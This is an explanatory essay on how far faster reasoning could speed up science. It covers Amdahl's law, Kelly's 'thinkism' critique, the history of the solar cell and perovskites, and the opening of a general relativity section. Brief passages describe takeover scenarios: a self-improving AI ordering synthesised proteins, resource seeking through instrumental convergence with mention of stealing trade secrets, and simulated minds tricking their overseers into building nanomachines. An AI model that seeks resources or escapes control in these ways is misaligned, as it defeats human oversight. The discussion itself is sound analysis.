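# Could a superintelligence work out energy and new technology for itself? What reasoning speed can and cannot do for science

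## The claim, the objection, and how to measure a research speed-up

Superintelligence usually means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work, though definitions vary slightly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, sets the threshold at a system more capable than large organisations of people. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises three forms described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary. A superintelligence could do what humans do but faster, consist of many smaller minds working together, or do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do.

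The faster mind, which Bostrom called a speed superintelligence, is the easiest to reason about because it thinks as well as a human, only faster. At 10,000 times human speed, a year of thought takes about 53 minutes and a century takes less than four days. The outside world would seem almost to stop, and a teacup knocked off a table would seem to take more than an hour to reach the floor. At a million times human speed, a thousand years of thought fit into one working day.

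Some writers conclude from numbers like these that a superintelligence would not need anyone to tell it how to get energy or build new machines. It could start from known physics and redo scientific progress in days or months. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as the later book, called human brain power arguably the main thing that limits how fast civilisation develops. If that is right, removing the limit should produce a great deal of progress at once. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes a current version of this claim from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to reach molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after it starts inventing. Genewein and colleagues are more guarded. They think AI progress may well accelerate, but they write that a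 superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and they list curing ageing and building Dyson spheres (swarms of solar collectors around a star) among the things nobody can promise.

### Three questions inside one

Would somebody have to tell a superintelligence how to make a solar cell, for example? This question combines three others: whether it would want to make one, whether it already knows how, and whether it could work out how.

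The usual argument about motive is that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to want energy. This follows from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share many intermediate ones, because energy, materials and computing power help with nearly everything. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) puts this in economic terms: a roughly rational agent buys resources where they are cheapest and looks for ways around obstacles to getting them.

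An AI that has learned from the human record has taken in textbooks, patents and journal articles about solar cells, so in the plainest sense people have already told it about them. The record lacks tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and never write down. A published recipe gives the temperature of a furnace, but it probably leaves out how an experienced technician can tell that the furnace is running badly, and the technician might struggle to explain it if asked. (Trade secrets are also missing from the public record, but somebody did write those down, and an AI could in principle buy or steal them.) Reading faster does not help an AI learn what was never written down. It could rebuild the skill through practice, but only as fast as the furnace runs, so an estimate of research time should count acquiring tacit knowledge as experiment time, not thinking time.

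What remains is whether a superintelligence could derive the part that nobody has discovered or recorded. This is where the real disagreement lies.

### Kelly against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, set out the standard objection in *Thinkism*, a September 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. He was responding to a story then popular among people who expected a technological singularity, a point at which self-improving machines make progress too fast to follow. In the story, a new smarter-than-human AI uses up the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design artificial proteins, and emails orders to several synthesis laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble into a tiny machine, which builds better machines. Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that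 thinking smartly enough about a problem is all it takes to solve it.

That label covers several separate arguments. Some data do not exist yet, so nobody can learn how a cell ages by reading everything published about cells. Some experiments cannot be sped up because they depend on processes with a fixed pace, such as a cell's metabolism. Others need large apparatus, and Kelly's examples are particle colliders and, in passing, fusion. Kelly thinks simulation does not remove any of these limits, because somebody has to check the simulation against the real process, which still takes calendar time.

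These arguments are not equally strong. A cell's slow metabolism sets a minimum length for one experiment, but it doesn't determine how many experiments a good scientist needs or how many can run at once. Physicists regularly get new results from old data, so the collider argument goes too far as Kelly words it, that physicists a thousand times smarter would know nothing new without one. The argument about missing data is harder to answer. If two theories of ageing both fit every observation so far, no amount of thinking about those observations will show with certainty which is right.

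Kelly's essay is milder than its title. Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science, hopes that it would do so significantly, and expects it to ask questions no human would ask. But Kelly denies that results would arrive within a day or a year of its appearance. Kelly writes that thinking is "only part of science; maybe even a small part," but gives no figure for the size of that part.

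### An early reply

*Think Twice* (2013), a blog reply to Kelly, usefully splits the dispute into two questions. The first is how much a given mind can conclude from a given set of data. The second is whether experiments can go faster than humans are used to.

The reply's evidence for its first point is historical. The Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first well-documented flight came in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but most of that time passed before the microscope was invented. So the pieces of many discoveries may be available for centuries before somebody puts them together. This is plausible for balloons but less so for microscopes, which needed clear glass and skilled grinding as well as the idea. Even according to the reply, ancient societies may have been too small or unstable to keep up the craft of complex gearing. Another example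 comes from perception: about half the people in one study recognised a portrait of Napoleon from a grid of six by seven pixels, roughly 168 bits. But they could do this with so little new data because they had already seen thousands of faces, and presumably other pictures of Napoleon. An AI that starts with all of known physics would be in a similar position wherever the new problem resembles old ones.

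*Think Twice* lists four ways to speed up experimental research: run each experiment faster, get more out of it, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones first. Labs can already run experiments in parallel. The reply describes a robotic screening system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Shrinking an experiment can also speed it up. A diamond grain dropped in a tiny vacuum chamber falls one millimetre in about 14 thousandths of a second, while a weight dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa takes more than three seconds to land, so the smaller gravity experiment gives results a couple of hundred times sooner. Shrinking doesn't help with studying a tumour's growth, because no smaller and quicker version would still be the same tumour.

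The reply's historical example of fast research is the Second World War, which it credits with producing radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers in six years. The list overstates the war's role, since Britain had working radar before the war and a German jet flew days before it began. Even if we accept the accompanying estimate, innovation ran only three or four times faster than before, and that took huge budgets and factories as well as more and harder-working scientists. This is far below a factor of ten thousand, though an AI might do better than the wartime scientists because it could copy itself and never tire.

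### Amdahl's law

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably be fatal to humanity, address the objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first concede that a civilisation that thinks a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, and they explain why with the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 0.2 hours and the whole trip to 1.2 hours, making it 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop, so no vehicle could make the trip more than three times faster.

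Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper by the computer architect Gene Amdahl on machines with many processors. If a share *f* of a job goes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

For the shopper, *f* is two thirds and *s* is ten, so the speed-up is 2.5. As *s* grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *f*), which here is three. The remaining slow part is the bottleneck, and it takes up nearly all the time once everything else is fast.

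Now suppose the task is not a shopping trip but a research project that would take human scientists ten years. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed takes over all the thinking, while the experiments and construction take as long as before.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Speed-up at 10,000× | Upper limit at any speed | Time for a ten-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 | 5 years |
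| 90% | 9.99 | 10 | 1 year |
| 99% | 99.0 | 100 | 37 days |

Raising the speed of thought from ten thousand to a million barely changes these results. The last row goes from 99 to just under 100. The results depend almost entirely on the share, *f*, which is hard to measure because scientists think while their experiments run. Speeding up thinking that fits inside the waiting time saves no time, so only thinking that holds up the next step should count towards *f*.

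Most published figures for the share are rough guesses. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, supposes that AI could address perhaps 30% of what slows down aviation, and gets a speed-up of about 1.4, since pilots need retraining and airlines must replace fleets. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine into 5 to 10. The formula gives this tenfold gain when a tenth of the work cannot go faster. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, adds institutional delays: data-sharing agreements between universities, hiring, visas and peer review. These delays slow human science today, but they are poor evidence about an AI that worked with its own copies and its own equipment, because it would not need visas or peer review.

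*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents, cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's counterpoint that extra capacity can go into doing more work in the same time. A superintelligence could use its fast thought this way, pursuing ten thousand research projects at once if it had the laboratories. That would greatly increase the total amount of new technology, but it would not finish any single project sooner unless another project's results helped.

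### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed split between the fast part and the slow part. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists this among the assumptions that no longer suit modern computers, and it suits research even less. Scientists form an idea, test it, and use the result to form the next idea. Their thinking in each round determines which tests the next round needs, so a scientist who thinks better may need fewer tests.

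This is the main reply that Yudkowsky and Soares make, and they name six ways in which more thinking can replace, shorten or combine tests:

1. Notice that earlier observations already contain the answer. They point to robots that learn to move partly or wholly in simulation.
2. Find a different test that is about as reliable and takes less time.
3. Run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel and pool the results.
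4. Test many things at once, accept that the data will be a tangle, and do the extra thinking needed to untangle it.
5. Build something that does the experiments faster. Their example is a single bacterium that carries the genetic code for every drug one wants to try, in place of a separate laboratory order for each.
6. Take the ten best guesses, build a device that works whichever of them is true, and run no test.

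Human scientists already do most of this on a small scale. For example, statisticians can estimate the separate effects of seven yes-or-no changes from only eight well-chosen runs, provided that the changes do not interact. But every item on the list has a condition. Pooling weak tests works when their errors are independent. If each test is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of 25 is then right about 98% of the time. But if all 25 use mice, and mice differ from humans in the respect that matters, the vote is little more reliable than a single test. The device designed to work under any of ten guesses fails if all ten are wrong. And the drug-making bacterium can't save any time until someone develops it, which is a research project that requires its own tests.

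Yudkowsky and Soares compare software with space probes as evidence that more thought can make up for fewer tests. Programmers can test cheaply, so they try things constantly and fix what breaks. A failed probe is very expensive, so engineers think much harder before launch and include flexible instruments that they can redirect from Earth. The comparison does show people replacing some trials with thought, but it also shows that this depends on earlier testing and knowledge, since probe designers work with well-understood physics and with parts that others have tested on the ground for vibration, cold and heat.

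They add that fast minds would study the bottleneck itself. A civilisation of the ablest humans at 10,000 times normal speed would soon see that it was always waiting for results and would try to shorten the wait, much as the Human Genome Project finished early because its methods improved along the way. How much time this could save is uncertain. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) estimates, as plausible upper bounds, that very advanced AI could make the cognitive tasks in biomedical research about 100 times faster and the physical tasks about 25 times faster. If a project's time is split equally between thinking and laboratory work, those speed-ups would make the whole project 40 times faster. Making the thinking 10,000 times faster without speeding up the laboratory work would make it only about twice as fast.

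One can write the trade-off into the formula. Let the mind do *k* times as much thinking as human scientists would have done, and let this cut the time spent on tests by a factor of *r*:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*)/*r* + *k f*/*s*)

When *s* is 10,000, extra thought takes very little time. In the ten-year project that is half thinking, a hundred times the usual amount of thought would be 500 years' worth, which the fast mind gets through in 18 days. Whether the extra thought is worth the time depends on how *r* grows with *k*, and the two camps seem to picture that growth differently. *r* has no obvious ceiling if the existing data already contain the answer, but it soon stops growing if they don't.

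Diminishing returns lie between those extremes. Yudkowsky describes a position, which he does not hold, that each further gain in results takes exponentially more thinking, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one. If, for illustration, every tenfold increase in thought halved the testing time, the best plan for the same project would be to think about 500 times as much as humans would. The thinking would take three months and the tests nine, so the project would be done in a year, nearly ten times faster than humans would finish it. That speed-up is about five times what the fixed split allowed, but only about a thousandth of the speed-up in thinking.

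The split can also move the other way. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalls that the first prize-winning experiments were fairly simple. Researchers made a flake, attached some wires and took measurements. Within a few years, a publishable result required a clean stack of graphene, boron nitride and more graphene, wired in exact places, and the base underneath then had to be destroyed. This is one person's recollection, and others in the thread instead blame bad organisation for the slowing of science. But if it is typical, the easy tests are done first, and a mind that finishes them faster will reach the slow ones sooner.

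The answer therefore depends on the technology as well as on the AI's speed. Epoch AI points out that people have thought hard about how capable future AIs might be, but much less about how hard particular inventions are. A nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe for anyone, however clever. Epoch AI proposes picking one technology, stating what the AI can do, and estimating how long the work would take. Past inventions help with this, because for each one can ask what people knew at the start, what they worked out by reasoning, what they had to measure, and what they had to build. The same four questions apply to technologies that do not exist yet, but what must be measured and built has to be estimated from designs and forecasts, so the answers are less firm.

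## The solar cell: how much of it could have been derived from physics

The solar cell suits Epoch AI's test well because physicists understand it thoroughly and historians have traced its invention almost day by day. It would also be a sensible energy source for an AI. Carl Shulman estimates on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium that covering the Earth with panels as efficient as the best laboratory cells could supply about a thousand times the energy civilisation now uses.

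### How a silicon cell works

Light carries its energy in packets, or photons, and a photon's energy depends only on its wavelength:

energy in electron volts = 1,240 / wavelength in nanometres

An electron volt (eV) is the energy an electron gains by moving through one volt. Green light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres (nm) comes in packets of 2.48 eV.

A silicon atom has four outer electrons, which it shares with four neighbouring atoms. These shared electrons hold the crystal together and can't carry a current. An electron that gains enough energy breaks free and can move through the crystal, but quantum mechanics forbids energies between the bound and free states. This forbidden range, called the band gap, is 1.12 eV wide in silicon at room temperature. A photon's energy in eV is about 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, so silicon absorbs light with wavelengths below about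 1,107 nm, which includes all visible light and some infrared. An infrared photon at 1,500 nm has only 0.83 eV and passes through. A green photon has 1.36 eV more than the band gap, but it frees only one electron, and the surplus becomes heat.

The freed electron leaves a hole in the bonds between atoms. An electron from a neighbouring bond can move into the hole, which shifts the hole to that bond, so the hole behaves like a mobile positive charge. If nothing separates the electron from the hole, they soon recombine and waste the energy.

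The p–n junction separates the electrons and holes. Manufacturers make the junction by doping silicon, which means adding small amounts of chosen impurities. A phosphorus atom has five outer electrons, one more than the bonds need, so silicon with added phosphorus has spare mobile electrons and is n-type, for negative. A boron atom has only three, so silicon with added boron has holes and is p-type, for positive. Where the two types meet, electrons spread from the n side into the p side and fill holes there. They leave behind positively charged phosphorus atoms, while the boron atoms on the other side become negatively charged. These two layers of fixed charge create an electric field across the boundary, which grows until it stops further net flow.

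The voltage across this built-in field follows from the doping:

built-in voltage = (*kT*/*q*) ln(*N*ₐ*N*_d / *n*ᵢ²)

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature and *q* is the charge of an electron. At room temperature, *kT*/*q* is about 0.026 volts. *N*ₐ and *N*_d are the numbers of boron and phosphorus atoms per cubic centimetre, and *n*ᵢ is the number of free electrons in the same volume of undoped silicon, about 10¹⁰. With 10¹⁶ dopant atoms per cubic centimetre on each side, the voltage is about 0.71 volts.

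When sunlight frees an electron near the junction, the field pushes the electron to the n side and the hole to the p side. Metal contacts on the two sides let the electrons return through an outside circuit, where they do useful work before filling the holes. In full sun, a good cell delivers about 40 milliamps per square centimetre at a little under the built-in voltage.

Purity matters so much because dopant atoms are so sparse. A cubic centimetre of silicon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so the doping in this example is one atom in five million. Silicon that is 99.8% pure has ten thousand times as many unwanted atoms as dopant atoms. Many are harmless, but some act as accidental dopants and others cause electrons and holes to recombine before they reach the field.

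### From Becquerel to Bell Labs

*Semiconductors 1833-1919* (Hempstead, 1977) begins the history of semiconductors with Michael Faraday, who noticed in 1833 that silver sulphide conducts better when hot, whereas metals conduct worse. In 1839 Edmond Becquerel put platinum electrodes into an acidic solution containing silver chloride and measured a small voltage when sunlight fell on it. According to *Gerald Pearson* (Hecht, 2021), Willoughby Smith found in 1873 that light makes selenium conduct better, and in 1883 Charles Fritts covered selenium with gold leaf to make a solar cell that converted less than 1% of the light into electricity.

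*History of Semiconductor Research*, a 1955 survey from Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, credits W. G. Adams and R. E. Day with making the first solid photocell, from selenium, in 1876. The survey counts four basic properties of semiconductors that experimenters had observed by 1885, when nobody could explain any of them: they conduct better when warm, they can pass current more easily in one direction than the other (rectification), light improves their conduction, and light can make them produce a voltage.

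Albert Einstein supplied part of an explanation in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets proportional to its frequency. This explained why weak blue light can knock electrons out of a metal when strong red light cannot, but not why selenium and copper behave so differently. Explaining that difference took quantum mechanics, which physicists worked out in the mid-1920s, and then the British physicist Alan Wilson's 1931 theory, which used energy bands to distinguish metals, insulators and semiconductors. The subject was still disreputable. That same year, Wolfgang Pauli, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, called semiconductors "a filthy mess" and wondered whether any existed, according to the Computer History Museum's *1931*.

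The silicon junction came from radio engineering. According to Riordan and Hoddeson's *The origins of the pn junction*, Russell Ohl of Bell Labs was looking for a good detector of very short radio waves. He tested more than a hundred materials and found that silicon was the most sensitive, but its behaviour changed from one spot on the surface to the next. Ohl guessed that impurities were responsible. In 1937 he bought silicon powder that was more than 99% pure and tried to fuse it in his basement. Two years later the Bell metallurgists Jack Scaff and Henry Theuerer melted silicon for him in quartz tubes filled with helium.

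One rod from these melts gave such erratic readings that the colleague measuring it sent it back. Ohl saw signs of a barrier inside the rod, took it for a defect, and advised Scaff to run the furnace hotter to prevent another. He didn't notice until 23 February 1940 that a desk lamp changed the readings. When he showed the rod to his superiors in March, a flashlight produced almost half a volt, more than ten times what the physicist Walter Brattain had seen from any other photocell.

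The ingot had cooled slowly, which separated its impurities into two regions, and a technician had happened to cut the rod across the boundary. Identifying the impurities took more luck. Some of the ingots smelled like old acetylene lamps when the metallurgists broke them open, and Theuerer recognised traces of phosphine, a phosphorus gas. The phosphorus levels were too low for their instruments to detect.

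In Kyiv, Vadym Lashkaryov found the same kind of junction as Ohl when he probed copper oxide and silver sulphide photocells. Europhysics News (2014) calls this the first demonstration of such a junction, though Ohl's notebook entries predate Lashkaryov's 1941 publication.

Hecht writes that Bell Labs returned to the solar cell in 1952 because the batteries that powered remote telephone equipment failed quickly in humid places. Daryl Chapin, the engineer on the problem, asked his friend Gerald Pearson about alternatives to selenium. Pearson took a piece of silicon that the chemist Calvin Fuller had doped with gallium, dipped it in hot lithium at Fuller's suggestion, and measured the largest current anyone had recorded from a solar cell. But the lithium drifted through the silicon, and good electrical contacts were hard to make. Replacing the lithium with phosphorus helped, but not enough.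 The team then doped the silicon with arsenic and let boron from a hot gas soak into its surface. Scientific American's *Celebrating the birth of the solar cell* puts the boron layer at less than a ten-thousandth of an inch (about 2.5 micrometres) thick. This cell, which Bell announced in April 1954, converted 6% of sunlight into electricity.

### A limit derived from theory

Chapin calculated that an ideal silicon cell could reach 23% efficiency. Real cells have since passed that figure, presumably because he relied on the properties of the silicon available at the time. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser derived an efficiency limit that depends only on the temperatures of the sun and the cell and on one property of the material, the width of its band gap.

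They first calculated the losses from using a single gap. Photons with less energy than the gap contribute nothing, and each photon with more contributes only the energy of the gap. A narrower gap therefore lets the cell use more photons but yields less energy from each. Treating the sun as a glowing body at 6,000 kelvin, they found that a cell could keep at most 44% of the energy, with a gap of about 1.1 eV.

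The next step uses detailed balance, the principle that in equilibrium every microscopic process runs as fast as its reverse. A cell in a dark room absorbs a little heat radiation from the walls. If it is at the same temperature as the walls, it must emit radiation at the same rate. It does this when electrons and holes recombine and give off photons. So anything that absorbs light, even a perfect crystal, must also lose some energy by emitting it.

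Let *N*_sun be the number of usable photons arriving from the sun each second, and *N*₀ the number that the cell exchanges with its surroundings in the dark. A voltage *V* across the cell means that more electrons and holes are present, which multiplies the emission by *e*^(*qV*/*kT*). The current is the charge of one electron times the number of electrons that are freed and not lost again:

current = *q* [*N*_sun + *N*₀ − *N*₀ *e*^(*qV*/*kT*)]

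At zero voltage the current is largest, but the power, which is voltage times current, is zero. As the voltage rises, the cell emits more light, until the emission balances the incoming light and no current is left. With Shockley and Queisser's figures, this happens at 77% of the voltage that corresponds to the gap. The cell delivers the most power at a slightly lower voltage, where its output is 86.5% of the largest voltage times the largest current. Multiplying 44%, 77% and 86.5% gives about 29%, and Shockley and Queisser published the limit as 30%. Later calculations with the measured spectrum of sunlight at ground level, and with a mirror behind the cell, raised the limit to about 33.7% for a gap near 1.34 eV.

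Silicon's gap is slightly too narrow, which lowers its limit to about 32%. Silicon also loses energy unavoidably through Auger recombination, in which an electron and a hole meet and pass their energy to a third charge instead of emitting a photon. This lowers the limit to 29.4%, but calculating that figure requires knowing how often the process happens in silicon, which people had to measure. *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency* (Bellini, 2026) reports a record cell from the Chinese manufacturer Longi that reaches 96% of the theoretical maximum.

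The derivation also shows how to beat the limit, because it assumes a single gap. Two cells with different gaps, stacked one on top of the other, waste less of each photon's energy, and the same reasoning gives them a limit of about 42%. *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* (Ojha, 2026) describes a two-layer cell that already exceeds the limit for any single-gap cell in ordinary sunlight.

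This is a lot to get from a few pages of physics. Somebody could probably have derived the limit 25 years earlier if they had thought to ask, since Max Planck's law of heat radiation dates from 1900 and the necessary theory of electrons in semiconductors from the 1930s. But Shockley and Queisser's equations don't show how to purify silicon or attach a wire to it.

### Starting in 1839, 1905, 1931 and today

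Suppose that a mind as good as the best physicists, but 10,000 times faster, had received everything people knew at one of these dates.

| Start | Already known | Not yet discovered | Not yet available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1839 | Light can produce a voltage in a wet cell | Electrons, photons, the periodic table | Silicon crystals, electric furnaces |
| 1905 | Electrons, light packets, the periodic table | The atomic nucleus, quantum mechanics, how atoms sit in a crystal | Pure silicon, controlled doping |
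| 1931 | Quantum mechanics, energy bands | Silicon's exact gap, which impurities do what | Silicon of 99.99% purity, furnaces for doping it |
| Today | Full theory and published recipes | Which new materials will last for decades | Nothing, for anyone with access to the industry |

In 1839 the reasoner would have had little evidence to work from. Becquerel's voltage might have come from heat, from chemistry or from some direct effect of light on electricity, and his results could not show which. The reasoner could still have planned a search. Chemists had known selenium since 1817, gold leaf was ancient, and instruments for detecting small currents dated from the 1820s, so an experimenter who tried every available solid under a lamp might have reached Fritts's cell decades early. That would have been discovery by trial, and it would have produced a cell less than 1% efficient, with no explanation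 of how to improve it.

The 1905 case is the hardest to judge. Einstein's packets of light imply that each material should stop responding to light above some wavelength, and a good theorist could have looked for that at once. But deriving the junction required quantum mechanics. Some clues to quantum mechanics had already been published. The colours of light that hot hydrogen gives off follow a simple numerical rule, and in some metals a magnetic field pushes the current sideways as though the moving charges were positive, which we now explain with holes. Human physicists also had results from after 1905. Ernest Rutherford's group found the nucleus by firing particles at gold foil, and from 1912 physicists used X-rays to work out how atoms are arranged in crystals. Nobody knows whether a better mind could have done without these experiments, but they were small and quick by modern standards.

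From 1931 the derivation looks achievable with pencil and paper. Band theory implies that an atom with one electron too many will release it into the crystal and that an atom with one too few will take one. As explained above for a silicon cell, charges then spread across the boundary and build up a field, which separates the charges that light sets free. Bardeen (1956), a Nobel lecture by one of the transistor's inventors, lists how much theory was in place before the decisive experiments, including the Soviet physicist Yakov Frenkel's equations for how electrons and holes flow under light. The Computer History Museum also lists a paper on rectification at the boundary between two semiconductors, which another Soviet physicist, Boris Davydov, published in 1938, two years before Ohl's observation. Shockley's *The Theory of p-n Junctions in Semiconductors and p-n Junction Transistors* (1949)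 gave the detailed theory of the junction. A mind that ran 10,000 times faster than a human would get through the 18 years from Wilson to Shockley in about 16 hours.

It would still have lacked some numbers. Silicon's band gap can in principle be calculated from quantum mechanics, but not by hand. Even now, the most common computer method gives about half the true value, and physicists need more elaborate methods to get it right. How far an electron travels before it recombines depends on the particular crystal and its flaws, so somebody has to measure it.

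Above all, in 1931 the reasoner would have had no suitable silicon. Commercial silicon was used in steelmaking and contained a few percent of impurities, whereas doping works only in extremely pure material, according to the Electrochemical Society. The chemical company du Pont first made silicon of 99.99% purity during the war, in a project with the University of Pennsylvania. *The Pure Stuff*, a participant's account in Invention & Technology, explains that du Pont's chemists came to the problem by accident while looking for a new white paint pigment, and did not know that anybody needed pure silicon. A reasoner who knew what to ask for could have avoided waiting for that accident, but would still have had to develop the chemistry and build the plant.

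Nothing about an ordinary solar cell remains to be derived today. To make one, an AI would still need materials, equipment, and the tacit knowledge of the people who run the furnaces. If it could not match modern factories, it might accept crude, short-lived panels that robots could replace cheaply. The more interesting question today is whether it could find a better material by thought.

### Perovskites: theory or trial?

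Perovskites are crystals that share the structure of a mineral of that name. Those used in solar cells usually combine lead, a small organic molecule, and iodine or bromine. In 2009 Tsutomu Miyasaka's group in Japan reported a perovskite solar cell that converted 3.8% of the light into electricity. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) reports the July 2026 edition of the standard tables, which lists a perovskite cell at 28.0% and a large silicon cell at 28.1%. Silicon cells took 72 years to rise from 6% to about 28%, while perovskite cells took 17 years to reach that level from 3.8%.

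Miyasaka's group found the material by trial. It was working on cells in which a dye absorbs the light, and tried a perovskite instead. Nobody had predicted that the perovskite would be exceptional, although the necessary facts had been known for decades. Christian Møller had reported in 1958 that related lead compounds conduct better in light, and Dieter Weber had made the organic versions in 1978. Their band gaps are around 1.6 eV, for which the Shockley–Queisser limit on efficiency is about 30%, so a physicist who checked the known crystals against that limit would have had good reason to list them as candidates.

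The list would have been long, however, and nobody was looking for the property that sets these perovskites apart, which is that most flaws in the crystal do little harm. Making them from solution is cheap but leaves enough flaws to ruin a silicon cell. Theorists explained this tolerance only after experiments had shown it. Their calculations are also less reliable than they look. A standard method gives nearly the right gap for the best-known perovskite only because two large errors cancel. The method makes gaps too small, and leaving out an effect of relativity on the electrons of heavy atoms such as lead makes this one too large. Computer searches for new materials have improved a great deal since 2009, so a similar compound today might not go unnoticed for thirty years.

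Theory did more for the improvement that followed. Researchers already knew what limits a solar cell, which losses to measure, and how thin layers should fit together, and they had equipment from earlier kinds of cell. But thousands of people were also trying recipes in parallel, so theory explains only part of how quickly the cells improved.

The work is also unfinished. The record cell measures 0.05 square centimetres, smaller than the cross-section of a peppercorn, and the best large perovskite module in the tables reaches only 19.3%.

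Durability is even harder to work out by reasoning alone. Moisture, heat and light all damage perovskites, and a panel should last for 25 years or more. Engineers shorten the wait by baking panels in hot, damp air, commonly at 85 °C for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The test is useful only if it causes the same damage as decades outdoors, and checking that requires panels that have spent years outdoors.

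### Rediscovery, for and against

The best argument for rediscovery is that little of the historical delay was necessary. Between Ohl's rod in 1940 and the Bell cell in 1954, hardly anyone was trying to make a better silicon solar cell. Bell Labs kept the junction secret during the war, and Ohl even cut the n-type part off his ingots before he sent the rest to Britain. The patents stayed classified until 1946, and little work followed until somebody complained about telephone batteries. Once Chapin asked the right colleague, the work took about two years. A reasoner who had derived the junction in 1931 would not have mistaken the barrier for a defect, and would have known from the start what to build, which impurities to try first, and roughly what efficiency to expect.

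However, when excellent theorists did design a silicon device on paper, it didn't work. *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors* (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997) describes how Shockley proposed an amplifier in April 1945 in which an electric field would control the current through a thin film of semiconductor. The theory of the day predicted that it would work, but every attempt to build it failed. By March 1946, John Bardeen had suggested that electrons were getting trapped at the surface and shielding the interior from the field. Physicists already knew that such surface states were possible, because Igor Tamm had predicted them in 1932 and Shockley himself had published a paper on them in 1939. But nobody could tell from theory whether a real piece of silicon had enough of them to matter.

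In November 1947, Brattain found a way round the surface states by putting the semiconductor in a conducting liquid. A month later he meant to insulate a gold plate from germanium with a thin layer of oxide, but the layer was missing. The current then changed in the opposite direction to what he and Bardeen expected, and this mistake led them to the first transistor. Solar cells are simpler than transistors, but they also depend on surfaces, impurities and contacts. The lithium that drifted through Pearson's first cell was a similar surprise.

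A faster mind would have recovered from each surprise sooner. Bardeen's five months of thought would have taken it about twenty minutes. But it would still have needed the failed device to learn which of many possible complications was real.

The dates allow a rough estimate of how much time faster reasoning could have saved from a start in 1931. The 6% cell came 23 years later, in 1954. About ten of those years went into laboratory work the cell needed: roughly four on purifying silicon (1937 to 1941), four on learning to grow large single crystals (1948 to 1952), and two on the cell itself. If instant thought had removed everything else, the cell would have taken ten years instead of 23 and arrived in 1941. If better choices of experiment had also halved the laboratory time, it would have arrived in about 1936.

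## General relativity: how far a theory can run ahead of data

General relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, is probably the best historical example for the view that science can be done mostly by reasoning. Einstein worked it out with pen and paper between 1907 and 1915, mostly from facts that other people had measured, and experimenters needed up to a century to check its predictions.

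In Isaac Newton's older theory, any two masses attract each other with a force

F = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. In Einstein's theory, mass curves space and time, and objects fall because they follow the straightest possible paths through the curved region. The two theories give almost the same answers where gravity is weak. They differ by a fraction of roughly *GM*/*rc*², where *M* is the mass of the planet or star, *r* is the distance from its centre and *c* is the speed of light.

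### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made a bold claim about this theory in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. In a world where Einsteins are common, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern that carries about four million bits over a month and a half. Scientists work out that the pattern is a kind of picture. After years of study, their two main theories are that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and none of the leading automaton theories. The third picture contains information about acceleration and forces a major change to the equations, but there are few surprises after that. Humanity learns that it lives in a simulation run by slow-thinking aliens, and eventually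 outwits them by getting them to build nanomachines.

Yudkowsky argues that humans, Einstein included, use only a tiny part of the information in what they see. He imagines a superintelligence that reasons perfectly from probabilities and watches through a webcam as an apple falls. By the third frame, he says, it would have come up with general relativity as a serious hypothesis, although it might rank Newton's theory higher. It might even guess general relativity from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

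Yudkowsky does not claim that the AI would know general relativity to be true. Data also matters more in his story than its moral suggests. The second and third pictures overturn ideas that the whole world had spent ten years on, and people read some of the aliens' physics papers before they design anything.

### Counting evidence in bits

One bit of evidence doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another. Bayes' rule gives the general case. For hypotheses A and B,

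log₂(odds after) = log₂(odds before) + log₂(*P*(data | A) / *P*(data | B))

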